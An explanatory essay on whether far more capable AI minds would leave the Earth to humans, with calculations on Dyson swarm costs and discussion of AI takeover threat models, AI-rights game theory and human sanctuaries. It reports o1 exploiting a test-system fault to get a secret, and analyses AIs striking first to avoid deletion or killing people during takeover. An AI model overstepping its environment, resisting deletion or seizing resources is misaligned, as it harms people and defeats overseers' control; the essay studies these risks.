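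Replacing the brain bit by bit would avoid having two candidates for the original person at once. Cohen imagines a man who replaces defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and calls the scene ghastly. Pugh and colleagues question whether it is. Few people feel that way about a pacemaker, and if each step leaves the man thinking and feeling as before, it is hard to say when he died. But a long series of steps that each seem harmless can add up to a large change, so the lack of an obvious moment of death doesn't prove that he survived.

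Uploading a mind could also lose what the body contributes. Hormones, heartbeat and digestion all affect how people feel, so a copy of the brain alone might be badly damaged. Engineers could simulate the rest of the body, and an uploaded person could then get hungry and enjoy dinner, but that hunger could be switched off. Much of human life, from cooking for a family to nursing a sick parent, gets its meaning from needs that nobody can switch off. Losing some of those needs would do no harm. Still, Cohen would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features, perhaps including envy, because they are part of the package that people cherish, though this is easier to accept about envy than about dementia.

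An upload would also depend completely on whoever ran the hardware. A tyrant can imprison or kill a biological person, but he could also make a thousand copies of an uploaded one or reset her to an earlier state.

A person who is unsure whether they would survive uploading has good reason to wait. Suppose a healthy woman of forty expects to live another forty years, and an upload would last a thousand. If there is a 4 percent chance that the upload would be her, uploading now gives her as many expected years as never uploading. But if she waits and uploads at the end of her life, she gets her forty years as well as the chance of a thousand more, apart from the risk that an accident kills her first. Humanity as a whole has a stronger reason to be careful. If uploading doesn't preserve identity, it kills everyone who does it, which could be a few people or all of humanity, even though the uploads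 will sincerely report that everything went well.

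## What would it cost to leave the Earth or the solar system to humans?

Biological humans need somewhere to live, and the Earth is the obvious place. To leave it to them, far more capable minds would have to give up some sunlight, some matter and perhaps some time. Most of the debate is about the sunlight, which is probably the smallest loss of these. Figures below without a named source are new calculations from standard astronomical values.

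### A hole in the swarm

The Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and is 149.6 million km from the Sun, so it catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light (a disc of area π × 6,371² out of a sphere of area 4π × 149,600,000²). *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the same share and compares it to asking a billionaire for $77. Over a billion years, the sunlight that reaches the Earth adds up to about five months of the Sun's total output.

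Keeping only the people alive would take much less sunlight than sparing the whole planet. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies together run on 800 billion watts. If crops turn 1 percent of sunlight into food, feeding everyone takes about one two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all the rest goes to oceans, forests, deserts and weather.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate how long it would take to build a Dyson swarm. In their scenario, robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to mine the planet and launch material into orbit, where it is made into collectors that beam back more power. Each batch takes five years to process, and half of the planet's material is usable. Because every batch speeds up the next, the robots dismantle Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Half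 its mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, which is thicker than mirrors need to be. The estimate depends on fully automated factories that can build more factories, but not much on the other details. If it is roughly right, a builder could complete a swarm without using material from the Earth.

The swarm would still need a hole to let sunlight reach the Earth. If the Sun were a point, the hole would take up 4.5 parts in ten billion of the swarm, whatever the swarm's distance from the Sun. The hole would have to follow the Earth round its orbit. To avoid moving it, the builder could instead leave a band clear, which would take up about 4 parts in 100,000.

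For the Earth to get full daylight, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun must leave the Sun's whole face visible. The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, so the light heading for the Earth forms a cone that narrows from the Sun's width to the Earth's. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the cone still has a radius of about 429,000 km, more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. A hole that size would take up 1.4 parts in 100,000 of a swarm at that distance, about 30,000 times the fraction of sunlight that reaches the Earth. A permanent clear band would take up 0.7 percent of the swarm.

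The band would also be hard to keep clear, because any orbit tilted relative to the Earth's crosses the Earth's orbital plane twice on each lap. Turning each collector edge-on while it passed between the Earth and the Sun would be easier. A collector orbiting in the Earth's plane at Mercury's distance would have to do this for about six and a half hours every 116 days.

Nearly all the light that passes through the hole misses the Earth, because by then it has spread over a disc about 2.2 million km in radius. Collectors just beyond the Earth could catch 99.997 percent of it without shading anyone. This would reduce the sunlight given up for the Earth from 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's output to as little as 4.5 parts in ten billion. The extra collectors would need about 0.04 percent of the main swarm's area, but each square metre would collect only about a twenty-fifth as much light as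 in the main swarm, so a builder might leave them out.

### Waste heat

A gap in a Dyson swarm for daylight would not be enough to keep the Earth habitable. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), a Dyson sphere must radiate all the energy it consumes as waste heat, except any it sends out of the system in another form, such as radio waves. If a complete swarm were built inside the Earth's orbit, the Earth would be dark but not frozen, because it would still receive about as much energy as before, in the form of infrared.

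If the swarm had a hole, the Earth would get its normal sunlight and this infrared as well. A simple balance of heat in and heat out gives a warming of about 65 degrees Celsius. Building the swarm closer to the Sun would hardly help, because the same total power would flow out past the Earth. The swarm would have to send its heat elsewhere, perhaps above and below the plane of the planets, or the Earth would need a shield of mirrors that reflect infrared but let sunlight through.

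A closed shell outside the Earth's orbit would not need a hole, but it would heat the Earth from every direction. If the shell's outer surface radiates the Sun's whole output, its temperature is 394 K divided by the square root of *R*, where *R* is the shell's distance from the Sun divided by the Earth's. The table adds the shell's heat to the sunlight the Earth absorbs now. That sunlight alone would keep a planet with no greenhouse effect at 255 K. The ground is about 33 K warmer than that and might not warm by exactly the amounts shown.

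| Distance of closed shell (Earth = 1) | Shell temperature | Warming of the Earth | Area compared with a shell at Mercury's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 1 | 394 K | 155 K | 7 times |
| 2.13 | 270 K | 57 K | 30 times |
| 5.2 (Jupiter) | 173 K | 12 K | 180 times |
| 11 (beyond Saturn) | 119 K | 3 K | 800 times |
| 30 (Neptune) | 72 K | 0.4 K | 6,000 times |

Published estimates of the warming from a swarm of solar panels near the Earth's orbit are broadly similar. Shaikh's *Kardashev's Curse* reports the physicist Ian Marius Peters's result that a complete swarm there would warm the planet by 140 K. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that life could persist on the Earth only if the sphere extended beyond the Earth's orbit. Peters suggests a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would generate 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm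 the Earth by less than 3 K. It would cover 22 percent of the sky, according to pv magazine. A cruder calculation, with black panels that radiate equally from both faces, gives a warming of 5 to 8 K, so Peters's figure may be optimistic. Peters himself thinks the Earth would need some system of temperature control.

Insulation could help if some of the energy left the shell's inner face as electricity. Suppose the panels turned half the sunlight into electricity for machines on the outside, which shed their heat through small, hot radiators. With insulation between the machines and the panels, the inner face would have to lose only half as much heat, and a closed shell could keep the warming to 3 K at about 8 times the Earth's distance instead of 11. Insulation without the electricity would achieve little, because the inner face would get hotter until the heat escaped.

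Building further from the Sun requires far more material for a small gain in energy. The theoretical limit on how much sunlight an engine can turn into useful work rises only from 89 percent at Mercury's distance to 98 percent at 11 times the Earth's. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) concludes that beyond some point the extra energy from a cooler shell isn't worth the engineering. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* finds that adding mass beyond a small sphere brings very little return. An efficient builder would therefore probably stay close to the Sun, where it would have to leave a hole for sunlight to reach the Earth and control where its heat went. Silicon panels might be an exception because they have to stay cool to work well, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made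 of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

People on the Earth would face a heat limit of their own. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) explains that the energy people use ends up as heat, and that directing extra sunlight to the surface from space would warm the planet further. Eight billion people could each use about 240,000 watts, roughly 35 times what the average North American uses now, and keep this warming below 1 K, not counting climate feedbacks. If the world's average use per person grew by 2 percent a year, it would reach that limit in about 235 years.

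### The Earth's matter

The Earth has about 3 millionths of the Sun's mass and 0.2 percent of the mass of all the planets, but half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. A builder that left the Earth to humans would lose little if it wanted hydrogen, but might lose a significant supply if it wanted iron or silicon.

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm uses less than 0.1 percent of the planets' total mass. Peters's partial sphere needs 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, more than Mercury could supply. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, Mercury contains only about 10²³ kg of silicate rock, and much of that is oxygen. The builder would have to take silicon from Venus, Mars, the Earth or somewhere further out. Overcoming the Earth's gravity to dismantle it would take only about as much energy as the Sun gives out in a week, so the difficulty of the work wouldn't protect the Earth.

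A mind that could convert matter into energy might get far more from the Earth itself than from the sunlight that reaches it. Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light. If the Earth were dropped into one, it would yield as much energy as the Sun gives out in about 2.5 million years. The sunlight that reaches the Earth in a billion years equals only five months of the Sun's output. However, the Earth's matter would still be there if its people left or died out, unlike sunlight, which is lost for good if the swarm doesn't catch it.

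Reserving the whole solar system for humans would mean giving up far more resources than reserving the Earth alone. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that a computer's ultimate capacity depends on the energy contained in its mass. People dispute whether anyone should use the Sun this way, but a mind that couldn't would have to give up nearly all the mass nearby.

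### The cost of waiting

Sparing the Earth could also delay expansion into space. The universe is growing at an accelerating rate, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord calculates that about three galaxies are lost every year, or one part in five billion of the volume that anything starting from here could ever affect. About 0.02 percent would be lost after a million years, and about 20 percent after a billion. These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, has a constant density. Current measurements are consistent with this, but it isn't settled.

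Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that, once the swarm was finished, six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send self-copying probes to every galaxy they could reach. Leaving a hole in the swarm for the Earth's daylight would lengthen the launch by at most a third of a second. If the self-copying machines weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the launch would take up to 11,400 years, so the design of the probes affects the launch time far more than the hole does.

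The Earth's factories might matter more than its sunlight, because the new minds would presumably begin with existing industry, and leaving it to humans might slow them down. In a ten-year delay they would lose about 30 galaxies, or two parts in a billion. If the whole solar system were off limits, they might have to build their first swarm around a Sun-like neighbour such as Alpha Centauri A, which is 4.4 light years away. The trip would take 44 years at a tenth of the speed of light, and building the swarm might take another 31 if there were planets to mine. In those 75 years they would lose about 225 galaxies, or 1.5 parts in 100 million.

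Those losses are enormous in absolute terms, since even one second of delay loses thousands of stars. Ord thinks the relative loss matters more for most purposes. A year's wait would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or improved the chance of success by as much. On that view, there would be little reason to disregard the Earth's inhabitants to save a decade, though a mind that cared about the absolute number of stars lost would disagree.

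### Shares of the cosmic endowment

Estimates of the number of reachable galaxies differ by a factor of about four. Armstrong and Sandberg give 4.13 billion, which *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* rounds to "about 4 billion". Ord gives 20 billion, rounded up from 17.5 billion.

About half of the difference comes from speed. Ord counts everything that light could reach. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes leave at 99 percent of light speed and then coast, losing speed as space expands, so they cover only about half that volume. The other half comes from which galaxies each estimate includes. Armstrong and Sandberg include only bright ones, and *A Map of the Universe*, their source, estimates that the observable universe has 170 billion of these. Ord uses a later estimate with about twice as many galaxies in the same volume.

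Slower probes would reduce the number of reachable galaxies far more than leaving the Earth or the solar system to humans would. At half the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's total falls to 116 million. Probes that stopped along the way to regain speed would reach more, about an eighth of Ord's total.

The next table uses Ord's estimates of the power of starlight and his counts of stars and galaxies.

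| What humans keep | Share of reachable starlight | Share by number |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ | Less than one star |
| The solar system | 10⁻²⁰ | One star in 10²¹ to 10²³ |
| The Milky Way | 10⁻⁹ | One galaxy in 20 billion |

The Milky Way's share is larger when measured by starlight than by number of galaxies, because it is much brighter than the average galaxy. Even if probes could reach only 116 million galaxies, giving up one would mean losing less than one part in 100 million of the total. Leaving humans the solar system would give up about two billion times as much as leaving them the Earth's sunlight, but either loss would be negligible to a civilisation that spread through the reachable universe. A mind confined to the solar system would have far more reason to object, because reserving all of it for humans would leave that mind with nothing.

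### The brightening Sun

The Sun limits how long the Earth can serve as a reserve. It brightens by about 10 percent every billion years, and estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable for complex life centre on roughly a billion years. Plants could die out sooner if carbon dioxide fell too low to sustain them. In about five billion years, the Sun will begin to swell into a red giant.

People could delay the heating by blocking some of the sunlight. A spacecraft can keep pace with the Earth at a point 1.5 million kilometres away, in the direction of the Sun. A shade there would need an area of at least 15 million square kilometres, slightly more than Antarctica, to block 10 percent of the light. If a swarm already surrounded the Sun, its builders could narrow the hole that lets sunlight reach the Earth.

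It might be possible in theory to make the Sun burn more slowly. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) calculates that a shell which reflected all the Sun's light back would make it swell and cool at the centre, so that it lasted far longer. This wouldn't save life on the Earth, because a planet outside the shell would get no light and one inside would be overheated by the trapped light. People would still have to move the Earth or leave it to survive after the Sun's present state ends.

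## Would far more capable minds bear that cost?

Far more capable minds would give up very little by leaving the Earth to humans, but they would still need some reason to do it. They might not bother to take the Earth, they might care slightly about the people on it, or they might find those people worth trading with. They might also think it wrong to take what belongs to others, or worry that a stronger mind was judging them. Some of these motives depend on humans having something to offer or threaten, so they would weaken as the gap in power grew.

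### Indifference

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues against a point optimists often make, that space is big, so a mind with a whole solar system to use could do without the Earth and would perhaps ignore the people there. The essay compares the Earth's sunlight to $77 of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which it puts at $170 billion. Arnault would never miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger unless he wants to. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, so any particular stranger would probably get nothing.

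Billionaires do give money away. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* mentions that Jeff Bezos had Apollo 11's rocket engines raised from the sea floor. But Bezos cares about rockets, which is Yudkowsky's point. His argument shows that the size of the solar system doesn't protect humans by itself, but it leaves open whether far more capable minds would care about anything human.

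A better objection is that an indifferent mind might want little and so have no reason to take what humans have. Yudkowsky replies that companies would not settle for such a mind. If an AI escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks training an AI on hard problems makes it persistent. When OpenAI tested whether its model o1 could break into computers, a fault kept one target from starting. The model found another fault in the test system, started a new copy of the target and had it hand over the secret text. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy mind might build hard-working servants, and that a mind with a hundred goals would keep wanting more energy if just one of those goals could always use more.

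The o1 example is weak evidence that an AI would want the whole Sun. A chess program contests every pawn but has no goals beyond the game. Yudkowsky's point about what companies would build is stronger. If there are many far more capable minds, a single one that always wanted more could take the sunlight unless the others restrained it.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has explained why an indifferent mind would probably use up the living world as well. It could take both the Sun and the biosphere, and living things would be worth harvesting as long as they yielded more energy than the harvest used. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning everything alive on a square metre yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. A rough calculation suggests that he is about right for land. All the living matter on Earth would yield about 2 × 10²²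 joules, which is more than thirty years of humanity's present energy use but only a twenty-thousandth of a second of the Sun's output. So the biosphere would be a valuable fuel for a mind that had just taken over the Earth's industry, but it would add very little to the energy supply of a mind with a Dyson swarm.

Soares also thinks that humans would remain a nuisance. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. A far more capable mind could perhaps dismantle the chip factories instead. But if it cared nothing for humans, it would choose that gentler method only if doing so took less effort.

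### Slight concern

Complete indifference is a strong assumption. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that even a very weak wish to be nice could save humanity. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, an exchange between him and Soares, he suggests that AIs that cared a tiny bit might let humans carry on with "1/trillionth of the universe's resources". If that means the reachable universe, that is at least a billion stars on Ord's figures.

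*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this concern might come from the human writing AI companies use to train their systems. Most humans would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no effort and carried no risk. The essay also observes that the species now at risk of extinction are the ones that take substantial resources to preserve, whereas minds with a large enough advantage would need few resources to preserve humans. If those minds also kept their own values from drifting, a slight concern for humans could last indefinitely.

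How much a mind would need to care about humans to spare them depends on what it would give up by doing so. Suppose a mind wants resources but also values sparing humans, and let *w* be that value as a fraction of the value of everything it could ever obtain. It spares them if *w* is larger than the fraction it would lose by doing so. A mind that could only ever have the Sun would lose 4.5 parts in ten billion by giving up the Earth's sunlight, so a *w* of one in a billion would be enough. For a mind that expected to spread through the reachable universe, a far smaller *w* would be enough.

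Far more capable minds could lose more from delay than from lost sunlight. Christiano has guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow a rapidly growing AI civilisation by more like a month than a year. At the rate at which Ord says galaxies slip out of reach, a month's delay would mean losing about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies, which is 17 times as much as a trillionth. A mind willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources would accept less than two days of delay.

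An impatient mind would need to care far more. If it valued everything 5 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of all it hoped for by about 0.4 percent, so *w* would have to exceed 1 in 240, which few people would call a slight concern. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises this problem and suggests that such a mind might turn the biosphere into computing hardware to finish its immediate projects sooner. Sparing humans would require the greatest sacrifice at the beginning, when the Earth is nearly all the mind has.

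The essay's defenders reply that the mind could scan everyone and rebuild them, or run them as uploads, when it was less busy. It could use even fewer resources by letting everyone die and restarting humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as the society the first children grew up in. This would satisfy a mind that cared about humanity in general, but it would do nothing for the people who had died.

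More capable minds could also care about the wrong thing. Soares argues that caring about weak beings is too vague to rely on, because it doesn't specify which beings count or what helping them involves. People who adore dogs, for example, have bred some that can hardly breathe. He concedes that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in exactly the right way, those people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks making an AI care even this much, in the right way, is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving AI good goals.

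Christiano answers that people who try to respect someone's preferences usually give weight to autonomy and self-determination, and that an AI could do the same without a perfect theory of what humans want. This is reasonable if the AI's concern for humans means respecting their preferences, but less reassuring if it is fond of them the way breeders are fond of dogs. Humans would also compete for its help with other weak beings, including other animals and all the AIs that later models have replaced.

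People who find this argument persuasive still don't expect most humans to be safe. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, predicts that a takeover by AIs with the wrong goals would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone, though he calls the subject very speculative. Christiano gives about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. AIs that cared a little about humans could still kill people while fighting for control, because they failed to coordinate with other AIs, or because they wanted something else more. Slight concern is therefore a much better reason to doubt that humans would go extinct than to feel safe.

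### Trade

Humans could also survive by being useful. The usual reason for thinking they would always be useful is comparative advantage, though that principle did not save horses. Yudkowsky illustrates it in the MIRI essay with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
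| To have 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To have 30 of each after swapping 30 Freedonian buns for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But in the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2¼ buns and Sylvania only 1½. Trading a hot dog for anything between 1½ and 2¼ buns leaves both countries better off. At two buns per hot dog, Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five.

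Like the horse, the Sylvanians may still be unable to live on what they earn. Suppose they need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns to survive the week but can work only 40 hours. Producing that much food would take them 50 hours without trade and 45 hours with it. Even at the best price Freedonia would accept, they would need to work more than 43 hours, so they would starve.

Trade doesn't protect them from conquest either. Suppose Freedonia becomes a thousand times faster at making both goods. It still gives up 2¼ buns for each hot dog it makes, so trade still saves Sylvania five hours, but it now saves Freedonia only 3.6 seconds. If taking Sylvania's land would save Freedonia more time than that, even after counting what it would lose in the war, a selfish Freedonia would take it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than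 their land. He also thinks it would be odd if humans could use the Earth's sunlight to make something a superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same sunlight.

### Contracts with AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue in detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade could still keep the peace. They begin with present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company may delete an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the courts and police will support the company. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and so do humans who expect the AI to strike. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this situation with example payoffs.

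| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The payoffs assume that a winner takes what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources, and that it is better to attack than to be caught defending.

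An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. Humans could then still make an AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. Suppose one-sided human aggression gives humans 5,000 and the AI nothing. If the right changed that split to 3,500 and 1,500, the AI would do better to obey than to fight. But this depends heavily on the numbers. If the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would want to keep more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

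Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. They don't think a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be enough, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each deal is worth 3 points to each side, and an attack ends all future deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001 points, slightly more than it could have gained by a successful attack.

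The model shows how peace could be worth more than an attack, but that threshold is too low. Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and say that including it would generally just raise the number of deals needed. But if deals are too infrequent, no number would be enough. If both sides value a point 5 percent less for each year they have to wait, one deal a week for ever is worth only about 3,100 points today. They would need more than about 83 deals a year for peace to be worth more than the 5,000 points from an attack.

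Each side must also trust the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack is still stable in their final game, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If peace is worth 5,001 points to each side, keeping the peace is the better choice only for a side that is at least 99.9 percent sure the other will do the same. If peace is worth 10,000 points, a side needs to be only 17 percent sure. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving each side a public sign of what the other intends.

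A harder problem is that an AI could trade for as long as trade was profitable and attack later. Past profits give it no reason to remain peaceful, so peace lasts only while future trade is worth more to it than an attack. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict, including an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But those people were dealing with other humans, whose productivity was not about to grow a thousandfold, as an AI's might.

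Whether future deals would be worth enough depends partly on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may hire humans to maintain its machines so that it can use every chip for mathematics. Humans don't need the chips, so it can pay them in energy or medicine. If it is short of energy, however, every worker uses up something it wants, so it would do better to take over the power stations and, in their words, let humans "starve in the dark".

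Salib and Goldstein think that trade could survive a surprisingly large gap in ability, and might even become more valuable as the gap grew. Its value would grow if the AI improved mainly at the task it values most, since doing anything else would then waste more of its time, but not if the AI improved equally at everything, like the faster Freedonia. They accept that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it could defeat humans with almost no losses, before they could even destroy their own resources. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way."

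The destruction a war would cause could protect humans even after trade had ended. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than that. Now suppose that a mind already has the Sun and only the Earth's sunlight is in dispute. That sunlight is such a small share of the total that fighting for it would not be worth even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. But if Soares is right, leaving humans alone would also be risky, because they might build a rival. The mind would compare the two risks, and humans could do little to make peace look safer except give up the means to build a rival.

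### Respect

A mind could spare humans without needing them or being fond of them, much as people tolerate neighbours whose hobbies they find pointless. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a nice agent as one that gives some weight to what others want because they want it. Such an agent would treat people's wish not to die as a reason not to kill them, even if their values seemed absurd. Clippy, by contrast, is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would use the atoms in human bodies to do it. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would face the same temptation.

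Carlsmith imagines a liberal society in which one group of kind, law-abiding people spends all its spare money on paperclips and stores them in its garages. Other people may think this is a terrible waste, but by ordinary liberal standards it is none of their business. He uses the term *meddling preferences* for wishes about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs. Far more capable minds might likewise think a planet of humans is a terrible waste and still leave it alone.

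In some ways, respect of this kind would protect people better than slight concern would. It rules out killing them even when sparing them means giving up a lot, so it could hold during the early period when a weak concern might fail. It also favours letting humans run their own affairs, whereas a mind that cared only about their welfare might want to manage them.

But respect for boundaries protects only what belongs to someone. People have a strong claim to their bodies and homes, and a much weaker one to Jupiter or to the sunlight passing Mercury. A mind that respected boundaries might stay off the Earth and still block its sunlight, if it thought that sunlight belonged to whoever captured it first. Carlsmith accepts that it is very difficult to decide when something comes to belong to someone, and he doesn't claim to have a settled theory. The norm against killing would help here, since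 a mind that knowingly froze everyone would be killing them.

The norms Carlsmith describes also allow some interference. For example, the police may enter a private house to stop a parent from torturing a child. Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer by very slow aliens who had something like factory farms. Fridman agreed he wouldn't slaughter the aliens to escape, though he might have good reason to change how they lived. Carlsmith thinks Fridman should mostly leave the aliens alone if they were peaceful and merely wasted everything on paperclips. Humans have factory farms, so a mind with these values might respect human lives but not human sovereignty over other animals.

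The main doubt is whether far more capable minds would have such values. Carlsmith describes how humans should treat beings with different values, but doesn't predict that AIs will treat humans the same way. Yudkowsky thinks that niceness is unique to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and won't appear in AIs by default. An AI trained on human writing will have read a great deal about respecting others, but it could understand the idea perfectly without being motivated by it.

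### Fear of a stronger judge

A mind that can overpower humanity may not be the strongest mind there is. Another commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI might preserve humans to demonstrate its trustworthiness to aliens, to the owners of a simulation it was living in, or to later versions of itself. Sparing humans would be good evidence of character because fear of retaliation could not explain it.

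Aliens would matter because a mind spreading through space could eventually meet them. According to the essay, civilisations should reach the limits of technology long before they meet, so neither side would have better weapons. They would have good reason to bargain over the border, and a record of treating weaker beings well might help a mind in that bargaining. The owners of a simulation would matter because they could be using it to test whether a new mind was safe, by watching how it treated the people who had made it. A mind that suspected this might treat those people well.

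Even a very faint suspicion of being tested could motivate a mind to spare the Earth's sunlight. If doing so means giving up less than a billionth of what it has, and failing the test would mean losing everything, a one-in-a-billion chance of being tested is enough. This motive doesn't depend on anything humans do, so it would remain however much more powerful the mind was.

An unknown judge could want anything. It might admire efficiency and punish a mind for wasting sunlight on humans, or it might care only about how the mind treated its equals. If such judges are as likely as one who rewards mercy, the possibilities cancel out. One reason to think they are less likely is that anyone deciding whether to live beside a newcomer would want to know if it attacked those who couldn't defend themselves. But nobody can say how much less likely they are, and the calculation depends entirely on that.

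A mind could also satisfy a judge while giving up little. Keeping a few thousand people in a comfortable habitat might show as much mercy as leaving humans a whole planet, and aliens who arrived millions of years later would have to rely on the mind's account of what had happened to everyone else. Later versions of the same mind would be harder to deceive. A mind that expected more capable successors might want a rule protecting whoever had been surpassed, because it would one day need that protection itself. But its successors could apply that rule to older AIs and not to humans.

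People have the same reasons for caution, since they can't rule out aliens or simulators either, but hardly anyone treats chickens better because of it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions the chance that the world is a simulation but leaves it aside as a huge complication. Far more capable minds might take the idea more seriously than humans do, especially if companies had tested them in artificial worlds during development, but it would be rash to rely on that.

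### The dangerous middle

Trade and the threat of war give far more capable minds a reason to bear the cost only while humans can still help or harm them. Humans needn't be equally powerful, but these reasons fail once a mind can replace human workers cheaply and win a war at almost no risk. Concern, respect and fear of a judge could survive any gap in power. But humans couldn't enforce these motives, so their protection would depend entirely on what the minds were like when they took control and whether they stayed that way.

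How much a mind gives up by sparing humans also changes over time. While AIs are roughly as capable as humans, sparing the Earth is a large sacrifice, but humans can bargain. Once a mind has a Dyson swarm, humans have nothing to bargain with, but it would give up so little by sparing them that even a slight concern for them would be enough. The most dangerous period comes in between, when a mind could take over the Earth safely but still needs the planet's factories and fuel to grow. Humans would then have lost most of their bargaining power, while sparing them would still be a large sacrifice. Respect might lead the mind to spare them anyway, as might a concern much stronger than one part in a trillion.

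That period could last for decades if Armstrong and Sandberg are right that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, though the mind might need the Earth's industry for only the first part of that time. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, because sudden growth in their power could destroy the reasons for peace. Such limits might postpone the dangerous period, but humans would have to impose them early, since they probably couldn't enforce them on minds already far more capable.

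## What protected human spaces have been proposed, and how much should be set aside?

Proposals for a protected human space range in size from part of the Earth's surface to a whole galaxy, and their purposes differ too. One author wants people to be able to go on living without AI, another wants them to think more calmly about the future, and others mainly want to keep robot factories away from homes and forests. The purpose affects who may enter, what people inside may build and how long the space has to last.

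### Five proposals

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed leaving the Earth to biological humans. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, he expected the successors of that period's simple industrial robots to run the whole economy. In his book *Robot* (1999), automated companies on the Earth pay taxes that support the human population, and their machines are built to obey the law. People may turn themselves into something far more capable, but those who do have to leave the planet. Moravec also thought that the inhabited part of the universe would eventually become one vast computing medium, so even on his account the Earth might not remain a human space forever.

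One scenario in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) divides the Earth into machine zones full of factories and computers, mixed zones where humans live alongside robots and uploaded human minds, and human-only zones. The human-only zones ban enhanced people and any machine with human-level general intelligence. Life there resembles life today, but with more money and less disease. Landowners elsewhere have grown rich by selling their land to the machines. Tegmark presents this as a possibility, not a recommendation. He doubts it would last, because superintelligent machines would have little reason to respect the property of people they could easily dispossess.

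*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes reserving the Earth or the solar system for humans only. The promise covers everyone now alive and has no time limit. The proposal leaves open whether their children could stay and who would guard the boundary.

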